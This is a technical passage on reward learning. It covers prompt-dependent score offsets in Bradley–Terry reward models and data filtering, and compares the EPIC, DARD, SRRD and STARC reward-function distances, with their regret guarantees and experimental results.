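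In this simple model, training never moves v from its starting value, because the gradient with respect to v is zero on every pair. If v starts at zero, the offset does no harm. A real network doesn't separate prompt features from response features this cleanly, so training can shift the scores of all responses to a prompt as a side effect. A feature can also mean different things in different prompts. A polite refusal is the best response to some requests and the worst to others, and a model that learns this from pairs needn't give a good refusal to one request the same score as a good recipe for another.

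The case for relying on raw scores is therefore empirical, and the results above are the best evidence for it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also split each HelpSteer prompt's responses in half and compared the average score of one half with the average human rating of the other, finding correlations of 0.22 to 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of only 0.38, so the models captured much of the difference between prompts that this test could detect.

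The same check failed on Reddit posts, where the label was the number of votes for each reply. The correlations were between 0.00 and 0.09, against 0.54 between the votes for the two halves. Votes partly reflect how many people saw the post, which is not in a reward model's input. There is also direct evidence of a misleading offset. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all 17 scorers tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed. For 10 of the scorers, the gap was clearly larger than in the human ratings. A filter using these scores would discard too many responses to long prompts.

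Offsets also vary between training runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model five times on the same preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, changing only the random seed. The share of score variance that was between HelpSteer prompts ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. When they trained the same model on ratings, this share ranged only from 0.43 to 0.48. Selections made with the Bradley–Terry scores had average ratings of 2.97 to 3.11, better than random selection but worse than the 3.20 to 3.26 for the rating-trained models. Part of this difference could come from how well each model ranked responses within prompts, which also varied between runs.

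Whether an unidentified offset is useful thus depends on the network, the prompts and the purpose, and a low training loss is not evidence either way. A developer can check by rating a sample of responses from the pool to be filtered, then comparing the average rating of those selected by raw scores with the average rating of those selected by centred scores. The result may not carry over to a different pool. A threshold that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six large models it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. The responses kept from HelpSteer2 were rated about as highly as those kept from HelpSteer, so HelpSteer2 may contain more good responses, but a developer could not have established that from the scores alone.

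### Reading difficulty from raw scores

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) drew conclusions about prompts from scores of this kind. They used a language model to label how difficult and how well written each prompt was in five public datasets of preference pairs. They scored both responses in each pair with FsfairX, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

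Average scores tended to rise with prompt difficulty, for both chosen and rejected responses. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that harder prompts are more likely to come with high-reward responses. Average scores rose similarly with the quality of the prompt's wording, which they took as evidence that poorly written instructions may make preference training less effective.

The chosen and rejected scores may rise together because harder prompts have better responses in these datasets, for example because the datasets' creators used stronger models to answer them. But the scores would also rise together if FsfairX's prompt offset increased with difficulty, even if the responses were equally good at every level. A second reward model would not distinguish these explanations, since it could have learned a similar offset. Human ratings of responses at each level could distinguish them if the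 annotators applied one standard to all prompts.

Djuhera and colleagues also used the scores to build a smaller training set, UltraMix. One filter kept a pair only if the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one, a comparison that offsets don't affect. In a separate test on HelpSteer3, this filter alone raised average benchmark results by 0.72 points for one language model and 0.37 for another. The next filter, which does depend on offsets, kept a pair only if the chosen response scored above the 25th percentile of its dataset, or the 80th for a dataset of code.

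The first version of the filtered set contained too few information-seeking and reasoning prompts and did slightly worse than the largest source dataset, TuluDPO, on a test of instruction following. Lower offsets for such prompts could have caused the shortage, but so could the filter on prompt quality. Djuhera and colleagues fixed the shortage by adding examples back, some chosen with a separate score threshold for those tasks. The final set was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better average results, 56.0 against 54.0 for a Llama model and 62.1 against 59.6 for a Qwen model. So a recipe that includes raw-score thresholds can work well, although this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the thresholds.

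### Labels that connect the prompts

Collecting ratings of individual responses can determine the offset. If annotators rate a, b and c at 3, 2 and 1, Model A's scores of 1, 0 and −1 are all too low by 2, and Model A′'s scores are all too high by 8. The squared error splits into error in the differences between responses to the same prompt, which is zero for both models, and error in the prompt's average score, which is 4 for A and 64 for A′.

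Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test how much the prompt average matters. They trained models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with the correct average rating for each prompt, with averages shuffled between prompts, or with no term for the average. Across 1,123 new prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter models selected responses with average ratings of 3.35, 3.23 and 3.23 respectively, against 2.85 for random selection. The model with no term for the average ranked responses within prompts most accurately, at 76.1% against 75.3% for the model trained on correct averages, so choosing a model by pairwise accuracy would have led to lower-rated selections.

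Ratings are hard to assign, which is why developers came to prefer comparisons. Sun and colleagues propose keeping comparisons but letting annotators compare responses to different prompts. In the running example, Model A implies that annotators would prefer e to b 95% of the time, while Model A′ implies that they would almost never do so. A few labels on that pair would rule out one of the models. Putting 50,000 prompts on a single scale takes at least 49,999 cross-prompt pairs if every offset is a separate unknown, though a network that predicts offsets from the text could learn from fewer.

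Sun and colleagues' own argument concerns the accuracy of the labels, not the offset. They assume that an annotator picks the truly better response with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in true value and β measures the annotator's skill. Annotators make fewer mistakes when gaps are large. In their example, the values of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. If β times the difference between two responses has a variance of 1, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly. With a variance of 4 they get 78% right, and with 10 they get 84%. (Sun and colleagues attach these figures to the variance of a single response's value, but they fit the variance of the difference, which is twice as large.)

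Comparing across prompts increases the variance of the difference in value, because the prompts' average values differ too. If the variance of the averages is three times the variance within a prompt, the variance of the difference rises from 1 to 4, and annotators' accuracy rises from 67% to 78%. Their Theorem 11 generalizes this. It assumes that the values for every prompt follow distributions of the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, though their centres and widths may differ, and that accuracy rises with the difference at a diminishing rate. Annotators are then on average at least as accurate on pairs from different prompts as on pairs from the same prompt.

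The theorem's weakest assumption is that accuracy depends only on the gap, whichever prompts the responses come from. An annotator who can easily tell which of two proofs is correct may have no idea whether a correct proof is better than a charming poem. The answer also depends on which question the annotator is asked. "Which response served its user better?" and "Which response would you rather have in a training set?" could produce different offsets for the same prompt, and neither offset would be uniquely correct.

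More accurate labels aren't necessarily more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the size of a gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.045 when one response leads by three points. Sun and colleagues note, in their analysis of how fast a network learns the reward, that the compared responses should be fairly close in value. Cross-prompt pairs of roughly equal quality would be best for determining offsets, but Sun and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect more accurate labels on those pairs.

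Sun and colleagues compare annotation within and across prompts in more than 12,000 training runs, which cover six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise. An experimenter can set the noise level only for simulated labels, so these runs can test how a reward model learns from cross-prompt pairs but not whether people can judge such pairs reliably. One compromise is to compare responses to similar questions, which people can judge more reliably. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier method, RPO, that trains a policy on such pairs and weights them by similarity. Chains of similar questions could in principle connect a whole dataset, but errors would build up along each chain, so the offsets between very different prompts would be the least certain.

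## Reward distances that remove shaping and scale: EPIC and DARD

Another approach is to compare whole reward functions rather than correct individual scores, using a distance that is zero whenever two functions differ only in ways that cannot change the best behaviour. The distances in this section come from research on robots and games. They apply to general reward functions R(s, a, s′), where action a leads from state s to state s′.

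### Why simpler comparisons fail

The ordinary distance between two reward functions is the square root of their average squared difference. For prompt 1, Models A and B are 10.1 apart by this measure, although they rank the responses identically. Dividing Model A's scores by 100 gives 0.01, 0 and −0.01. This rescaled reward and its negative rank the responses in opposite orders, but they are only 0.016 apart. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in general, rescaling can make the distance arbitrarily large between rewards that order all policies the same way, or arbitrarily small between rewards that order them in opposite ways.

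The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how it behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, where a rollout is a policy's run through an environment. The method is slow, and when the policy does badly, the cause may be the training algorithm rather than the reward.

A policy can also do well when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a robot can go to any of three rooms, and its user prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. A learned reward that switches the order of the last two still sends the robot to the first room, so testing the policy doesn't reveal the error. If somebody later locks the first room, the robot goes to the room the user likes least.

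### EPIC's canonical reward

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no policy training. Two reward functions are equivalent under EPIC if multiplying one by a positive number and adding potential shaping gives the other. Potential shaping is the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which never changes the optimal policies.

The first step is canonicalization, which replaces all rewards that differ only by shaping with one representative. The canonical reward is

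C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E denotes an average over the capital letters. S and S′ are independent draws from one distribution over states, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions.

The formula removes shaping by cancelling the pot
entials that shaping adds to a step's reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The average reward for a step out of s also contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the −Φ(s) term. The average reward for a step out of s′ contains −Φ(s′), so adding γ times that average cancels the γΦ(s′) term.

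These two averages bring in the potentials of random next states, which add up to γ²m − γm, where m is the average potential. The last term of the formula, −γ times the average reward over all random steps, cancels this by contributing −γ(γm − m) = −γ²m + γm. The cancellation works only because S and S′ have the same distribution and therefore the same average potential.

Suppose the can-collecting robot earns 1 for every step that ends with a high battery and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.9, we shape this reward using a potential of 10 for a high battery and 0 for a low one. The averages in the table give both battery levels equal weight, and we assume the choice of action doesn't affect the reward.

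| Battery before and after the step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical reward of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Low, high | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| High, low | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| High, high | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, a step out of the low state earns 5 on average and a step out of the high state earns −5, so the average over all steps is 0. The canonical reward for going from low to high is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.5. Under the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the canonical reward for the same step is also 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5.

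### The Pearson distance and the coverage distribution

Canonicalization does not remove scale. For that, EPIC uses the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, which positive rescaling cannot change, and converts it into the Pearson distance

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the robot example, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.71 before canonicalization, so they would be 0.38 apart, but after canonicalization the distance is 0.

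EPIC is a pseudometric, so it behaves like an ordinary distance except that two different rewards can be at distance zero. It is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances to any third reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest a use for the triangle inequality. If evaluating the true reward takes a lot of resources, a benchmark's creators can build a stand-in for it once. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

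One also has to choose the coverage distribution, which supplies the transitions for the correlation. A difference between rewards on transitions that this distribution never produces has no direct effect on the correlation. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions broadly. Broad coverage also limits the effect of any single error on the averages in the canonical reward. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, an error of 1 in the reward for one transition changes the adjustment to any reward by at most about 0.0025.

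### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the value lost, by one reward's measure, through following the policy that another reward prefers. Let R1 be the reward that measures the loss and R2 the reward that the policy maximizes. Theorem 4.9 of Gleave and colleagues states that for finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R1‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance between R1 and R2, and ‖R1‖ is the root mean square of R1 over the coverage distribution.

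The constant K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two optimal policies do. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If a policy makes some transition 20% of the time and the coverage distribution gives it a probability of 1%, K must be at least 20. If the coverage distribution gives it zero probability, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

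The proof first divides each canonical reward by its root mean square. The average absolute difference between the two results is at most 2D. Under any relevant policy, the average difference at each step is at most K times this, so with discounting, switching rewards changes the policy's return by at most 2KD / (1 − γ). The policy that is best under the second reward can therefore lose at most twice as much under the first, or 4KD / (1 − γ). Converting this loss back to the units of R1 multiplies it by the root mean square of R1's canonical version, which is at most 4‖R1‖, and this gives the factor of 16.

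The proof uses the dynamics only through K, so the guarantee also covers untested environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes what the optimal policies would do there. The rollout method, by contrast, measures regret only in the test environment. A second theorem extends the result to continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards change smoothly.

However, the guarantee is loose. In a grid of nine squares with five actions, rewards of 1 or −1, and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200. If the coverage distribution is uniform over all 405 combinations of square, action and next square, K can be as high as 405, and the theorem limits regret to less than 200 only if D is below 0.0003. If each action leads to one known square, only 45 transitions are possible. Restricting coverage to those lowers K to at most 45 and raises the threshold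 to 0.003. The learned rewards in the experiments below are all more than 0.003 from the true reward, so the evidence that EPIC is useful in practice comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

The limit must include the norm ‖R1‖ because regret is in the units of R1, while D has no units. Tripling R1 triples both the regret and the limit. But the norm also grows with shaping, which doesn't affect regret. In the robot example, the norm is 0.71 for the original reward and 7.1 for the shaped one, so shaping makes the limit ten times looser. Skalse and colleagues therefore prefer to measure regret relative to the difference between the best and worst possible returns, a stricter standard that EPIC provably fails.

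Gleave and colleagues also note that some of the theory fails if the coverage distribution differs from the distributions used for canonicalization. The proof above requires canonical rewards to average zero over the coverage distribution. This is guaranteed if the state, action and next state are drawn independently from the same distributions as S, A and S′. In most of their experiments, the transitions came from rollouts, in which the next state depends on the state and the action.

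A large distance between two rewards does not guarantee high regret. If every action leads to a random state and the reward depends only on the states, all policies earn the same return, so regret is zero however far apart the rewards are. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between reward functions can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments.

### Tests on hand-written rewards

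Gleave and colleagues first compared rewards whose relationship they already knew. On a three-by-three grid, one reward was a rescaled and shaped version of another. The two looked quite different when plotted, but their EPIC distance was 0.

Two other rewards on the grid, Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27 even though they have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row, which loses 1 unit of reward but avoids the risk of losing 4 by falling off a "cliff". A rollout test on a grid without slipping could therefore make the two rewards wrongly appear equivalent.

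Gleave and colleagues had no established distances to compare EPIC with, so they devised two baselines. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) applies the Pearson distance to the returns of whole episodes. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the rewards equivalent to the first reward for the one closest to the second, then divides the distance between them by a normalizing distance to remove the scale.

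"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tested EPIC, NPEC and ERC on PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach its centre. One test compared a bonus for being near the centre with a shaped version of the same bonus. The correct distance between these rewards is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56.

NPEC fails here because of errors in its gradient descent search over possible potentials. On two more complex tasks, its results often exceeded 1, the theoretical maximum. Its results can also depend on which reward comes first.

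ERC fails because episodes in PointMass start in different places. Shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on its starting state, just as a prompt offset changes the scores of all responses to a prompt. If two unrelated rewards both have a very large potential at one starting state, every episode from that state gets a much lower return under both, and the correlation approaches 1. The correlation approaches −1 if the potential is large and positive in one reward but large and negative in the other. ERC works if all episodes start in the same state and either end in the same state or continue forever with discounting.

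EPIC was also fast to compute. For 25 comparisons on PointMass, a version with fewer samples took 17 seconds and gave 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. NPEC took more than eight hours, and training policies for the rollout method would have taken about four hours.

### Learned rewards in a maze

A harder test for EPIC is predicting how well a policy will do after training on a learned reward. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways: by regression on the true reward's values, from comparisons of trajectories, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. They used the true reward to produce all the labels and train the expert.

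They measured each learned reward's distance from the true one under three coverage distributions, with transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert, or a mixture that switches between the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall moved, and measured the policies' returns under the true reward.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, expert coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
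|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small distances produced good policies in both mazes and the two with large distances produced bad ones, even though all the distances were computed from transitions in the original maze. Each learned reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two between coverage distributions, and their order stayed the same. NPEC was much more sensitive to the coverage distribution. The first AIRL reward's NPEC distance was 96 times that of the comparison-trained reward under random coverage,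 but only twice as large under expert coverage.

Small differences in distance within the better group are less informative. In the test maze, the reward learned from comparisons had a larger distance than the one learned by regression, but training on it produced a better policy. That policy also outperformed the one trained on the true reward. No policy should score higher on the true reward than one trained on it, so this result must come from imperfect training. Evaluation by rollouts has this problem, and EPIC avoids it.

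The two AIRL rewards also show how much the choice of transitions matters. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions AIRL's own policy made but wrong on those an untrained policy makes.

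The last row of the table shows Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to defeat their method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. That state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so the random policy rarely reaches it. The expert has no reason to go there. Under expert coverage, Mirage therefore looks as good as the true reward, but policies trained on it do about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward.

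The mixture exposes the flaw, with a distance of 0.397, because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones make it stray from the goal. Gleave and colleagues knew where they had put the mirage, but a developer who doesn't know where a learned reward is wrong cannot be sure that any particular mixture will take the agent there. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that every method that treats a reward as a black box, including the rollout method, has this limitation.

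Coverage that is too narrow can also make a good reward look bad. When rollouts stayed inside a tiny square away from the goal, the distance for the regression reward rose to 0.705, from at most 0.036. That was close to the 0.713 for the first AIRL reward and worse than the 0.558 for the second.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical reward draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include steps between any two states, even steps that can't happen. A hand-written reward formula may well give sensible values for such steps, but a neural network has learned only from possible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward's value for this step is likely to be arbitrary because the training data contains nothing like it. EPIC still uses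 such values to adjust the reward for every ordinary step.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic next states. Its transformed reward is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that a random action can reach from s, and S″ is one that a random action can reach from s′. The potentials cancel as they do in EPIC, and the last step is again the Pearson distance.

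In DARD, the steps from s and s′ are all possible, but the step from S′ to S″ in the last term may not be. Suppose a robot in a corridor can move one square at a time and steps from square 5 to square 6. S′ can then be square 4 and S″ square 7, so the last term can include a jump of three squares. EPIC would include jumps along the whole corridor.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. They compared the true reward with five others. One was simply a shaped version of it, and both distances correctly put it at 0. The other four were:

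- **Noise:** a shaped version of the true reward that returns random noise for impossible transitions.
- **Regression, shuffled:** a network trained on shaped rewards for randomly combined states, which match the transitions that EPIC uses.
- **Regression, real:** the same kind of network trained only on transitions that occurred.
- **Comparisons:** a network trained on comparisons of trajectories.

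The distances below use transitions from a random policy, and the returns are those of policies trained on each reward.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
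| Regression, real | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards train equally good policies in Bouncing Balls, but their EPIC distances are 0.014 and 0.690. The main difference between them is whether the network saw impossible transitions during training, which supports Wulfe and colleagues' explanation. The size of the effect may not be typical, because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the Bouncing Balls networks input features, such as squared distances between s and s′, that become extreme when the two states are far apart.

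In Reacher, the policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons did much worse than the policy trained on the reward learned by regression on real transitions, with a return of 32.8 against 82.3. EPIC rates the comparison reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward, but DARD orders the two correctly. In Bouncing Balls, both distances order this pair correctly. The evidence that DARD ranks realistic learned rewards better than EPIC therefore comes from one pair in one environment, although the order was the same under expert coverage.

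DARD distances from different environments are not comparable. A distance of 0.110 corresponds to a good policy in Bouncing Balls, while 0.064 corresponds to a poor one in Reacher. Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher and found that smaller DARD distances generally corresponded to higher returns. In some of the exceptions, the reward was close to the true one but too sparse for the policy to learn from in the time allowed.

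### What DARD gives up

EPIC's use of impossible transitions is an advantage if the environment changes and some of them become possible. DARD assumes that the dynamics are known and will stay about the same. That assumption is reasonable for a robot arm, but less so for a reward that developers intend to reuse in many environments.

If the dynamics are unknown, one can learn a model of them, which adds another source of error. In Bouncing Balls, replacing the hand-written model with a learned one changed the distances very little. In Reacher under expert coverage, the same replacement lowered the distance for regression on real transitions from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model tended to overestimate how far the arm would end up from the target, so it produced fewer of the borderline cases on which the rewards disagreed.

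The same kind of error could hide a serious flaw. Collisions are rare in driving data, so a learned transition model might never predict one. DARD could then give a distance of zero to two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions, unless the transitions used for the comparison include collisions.

DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. The transformation subtracts the rewards of nearby steps, and if they are almost equal, little remains except the network's errors. Wulfe and colleagues saw this in the maze task from Gleave and colleagues' experiments. A regression reward had an EPIC distance of 0.015 from the true reward under random coverage but a DARD distance of 0.195. When they made each time step five times as long, so that consecutive states were further apart, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They had already lengthened the time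 steps in Reacher for this reason.

Nobody has proved that a small DARD distance limits regret. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the last term of the transformation, which depends on s and s′ together. A shaping bonus is always a term that depends only on s′ minus a term that depends only on s, so DARD's transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original and may rank policies differently. EPIC's canonical reward always has the same optimal policies as the original. In a benchmark with random rewards in small random environments, the two distances predicted regret about equally well, but those rewards were not learned from data, so they had no unreliable region for DARD to avoid.

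### When only some rewards are known

Both distances assume that one can look up the reward for any transition. A neural network always returns a number, though it may be a poor one. But sometimes the only record of a reward is a list of values that omits most transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a ten-by-ten grid. It has 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

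When transitions are missing, EPIC's averages are wrong because the usual estimate sums only the known rewards but divides by the full number of transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every step, shaped with random potentials of magnitude up to 20. The canonical reward should be 0 whatever the potentials are. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with 33% missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. The shaping that remained would make two equivalent rewards look different.

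DARD is more stable in this example because it needs fewer transitions, and they are closer together. Nyanhongo and colleagues' distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), starts from averages over transitions that follow the environment's dynamics and adds four more averages to cancel the remaining potentials. They prove that regret goes to zero as the SRRD distance does. When transitions are missing, SRRD still does not remove all the shaping, because two of the added averages rely on transitions that are often absent. DARD and SRRD also take more computation than EPIC. With two samples of 1,000 each, they need about a billion operations, while EPIC needs on the order of a million.

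## STARC distances, and reward distances for language models

Potential shaping and changes of scale don't affect EPIC and DARD distances, but S′-redistribution can. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. In a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of these three changes. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that are unaffected by any of the three.

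### Canonicalize, divide, measure

Computing a STARC distance takes three steps. The first replaces each reward with a canonical version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. This step must be linear and may change a reward only through shaping and S′-redistribution, so the canonical reward orders policies as the original does. The second step removes the scale by dividing the canonical reward by its norm, a measure of its overall size. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere is left unchanged. The third step measures how far apart the two results are, using a norm or another measure that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between them.

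Canonicalization can use the value function of any fixed policy π. The value V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s for a robot that follows π. The canonical reward for taking action a in state s is the average, over the next states S′ that the action can lead to, of

R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).

Skalse and colleagues call this Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. It equals the gain from taking action a once and then following π, rather than following π from the start. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels what the shaping added to the reward. Averaging over next states removes S′-redistribution.

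Suppose the can-collecting robot can always choose between recharging, which leaves the battery high, and searching, which leaves it high with probability 0.5. It earns 1 for every step that ends with a high battery. If π chooses each action half the time, the robot earns 0.75 per step on average, and with γ = 0.9 the value of both states is 7.5. The canonical reward is 1 − 7.5 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 0.25 for recharging and −0.25 for searching.

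Suppose we shape the reward with a potential of 10 for a high battery and 0 for a low one. Going from low to high now earns 10, and the value of the high state falls to −2.5. Recharging from a low battery still has a canonical reward of 10 − 7.5 + 0.9 × (−2.5) = 0.25. The canonical rewards also stay the same if every search has a reward of 0.5, however it ends. Every policy has the same expected return under this last reward as under the original, but the EPIC distance between the two is 0.38 when every combination of states and actions has equal weight.

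### What a STARC distance guarantees

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards, R1 and R2, order all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove two results about nonzero distances, both concerning regret as a share of the range between the highest and lowest returns that any policy can get under R1. Suppose somebody replaces one policy with another that is at least as good under R2.

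- **Soundness:** the loss under R1 is at most U × d of the range, where d is the distance between the rewards and U is a constant that doesn't depend on them.
- **Completeness:** for some such replacement, the loss is at least L × d of the range, where L is another constant.

A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the worst-case regret to be small.

For each policy, we can count how often it makes each transition, discounting later steps. The policy's return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so each policy is a point in a space, and each reward defines a direction in which returns rise. If two rewards R1 and R2 have different directions, we can move between policies at right angles to R2's direction, so that the return under R2 stays constant while the return under R1 falls. The return under R1 falls faster when the angle between the two directions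 is wider. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of this angle, once we ignore the parts of each reward that don't affect the order of policies.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete must stay within constant factors of each other, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. But the constants depend on the environment and can be large, and a constant factor is enough to change which of two learned rewards looks better. For example, if two distances can differ by a factor of up to four, one might put two learned rewards at 0.1 and 0.2 from the true reward, while the other puts them at 0.3 and 0.25. This reverses their ranking, and a developer can't use the theorem to decide which ranking is right.

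The guarantee also covers replacements that nobody would make. In the earlier three-room robot example, the learned reward switched the order of the two worse rooms. STARC gives it a positive distance from the true reward because moving from the second-best room to the worst would increase the learned reward, even though its optimal policy is correct. This strictness is useful if the best room might be locked. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

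### Why EPIC is not sound

Skalse and colleagues extend the regret bound for EPIC from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. The bound is relative to the size of the reward R1 rather than the range of returns, and a reward can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

For example, suppose a robot can search the left or the right side of an office, and either way the battery ends up high half the time. R1 gives 1 for the left and −1 for the right, while R2 gives the opposite. Suppose both rewards also add 100 when the battery ends up high and subtract 100 when it ends up low. This battery term averages zero for both actions, so the best policy under R2 is still the worst one under R1. But the term dominates both rewards, so their correlation is 0.9998 and their EPIC distance is 0.01. If the term is ±1,000 instead, the distance falls to 0.001. Optimizing R2 still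 loses the whole range of expected reward under R1, however small the distance gets, so no constant U can satisfy the definition of soundness.

The original bound still holds because the size of R1 grows as the distance shrinks, keeping their product at 1 for any size of bonus. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is equally likely to start with a high or a low battery, the regret is 20 and the bound from Gleave and colleagues' theorem is 320, whatever the bonuses are.

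This counts against EPIC only if the environment will not change. If searches on the left started to end with a high battery 60% of the time, bonuses of 100 would add 20 to the average reward for going left, and both rewards would favour the left. EPIC is meant for comparisons that hold across environments, and by that standard these two rewards are similar. STARC gives the better answer when the environment is known and fixed.

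A second problem remains even if the environment can change. Suppose two rewards, R1 and R2, are nonzero only for one action in one state. After that action, R1 is 1 if the robot stays where it is and 0.1 if it moves to the next room, and R2 swaps these values. In any environment, both rewards rank policies by how often they take that action, yet the EPIC distance is positive. DARD can have a similar problem in a known environment. Skalse and colleagues describe three states that the agent always visits in the same order, and two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. Every policy gets the same return under both rewards, but the DARD distance isn't zero.

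### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 pseudometrics, one of which was regret, on 49,152 pairs of rewards. The environments were random, with 32 states and 4 actions, and each action could lead to about five states. Two random rewards are almost always unrelated, so for each random pair they also moved from the first reward to the second in 16 steps to get pairs with many degrees of similarity. They measured regret by evaluating each reward's optimal policy under the other reward and averaging the two losses, each as a share of the range of possible returns.

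The table shows the correlation with regret for several combinations of canonicalization and norm. Each combination uses the same norm for dividing and measuring. The L2 norm is based on squares and the L1 norm on absolute values. The weighted versions weight each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't count.

| Canonicalization | L2 | Weighted L2 | L1 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
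| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
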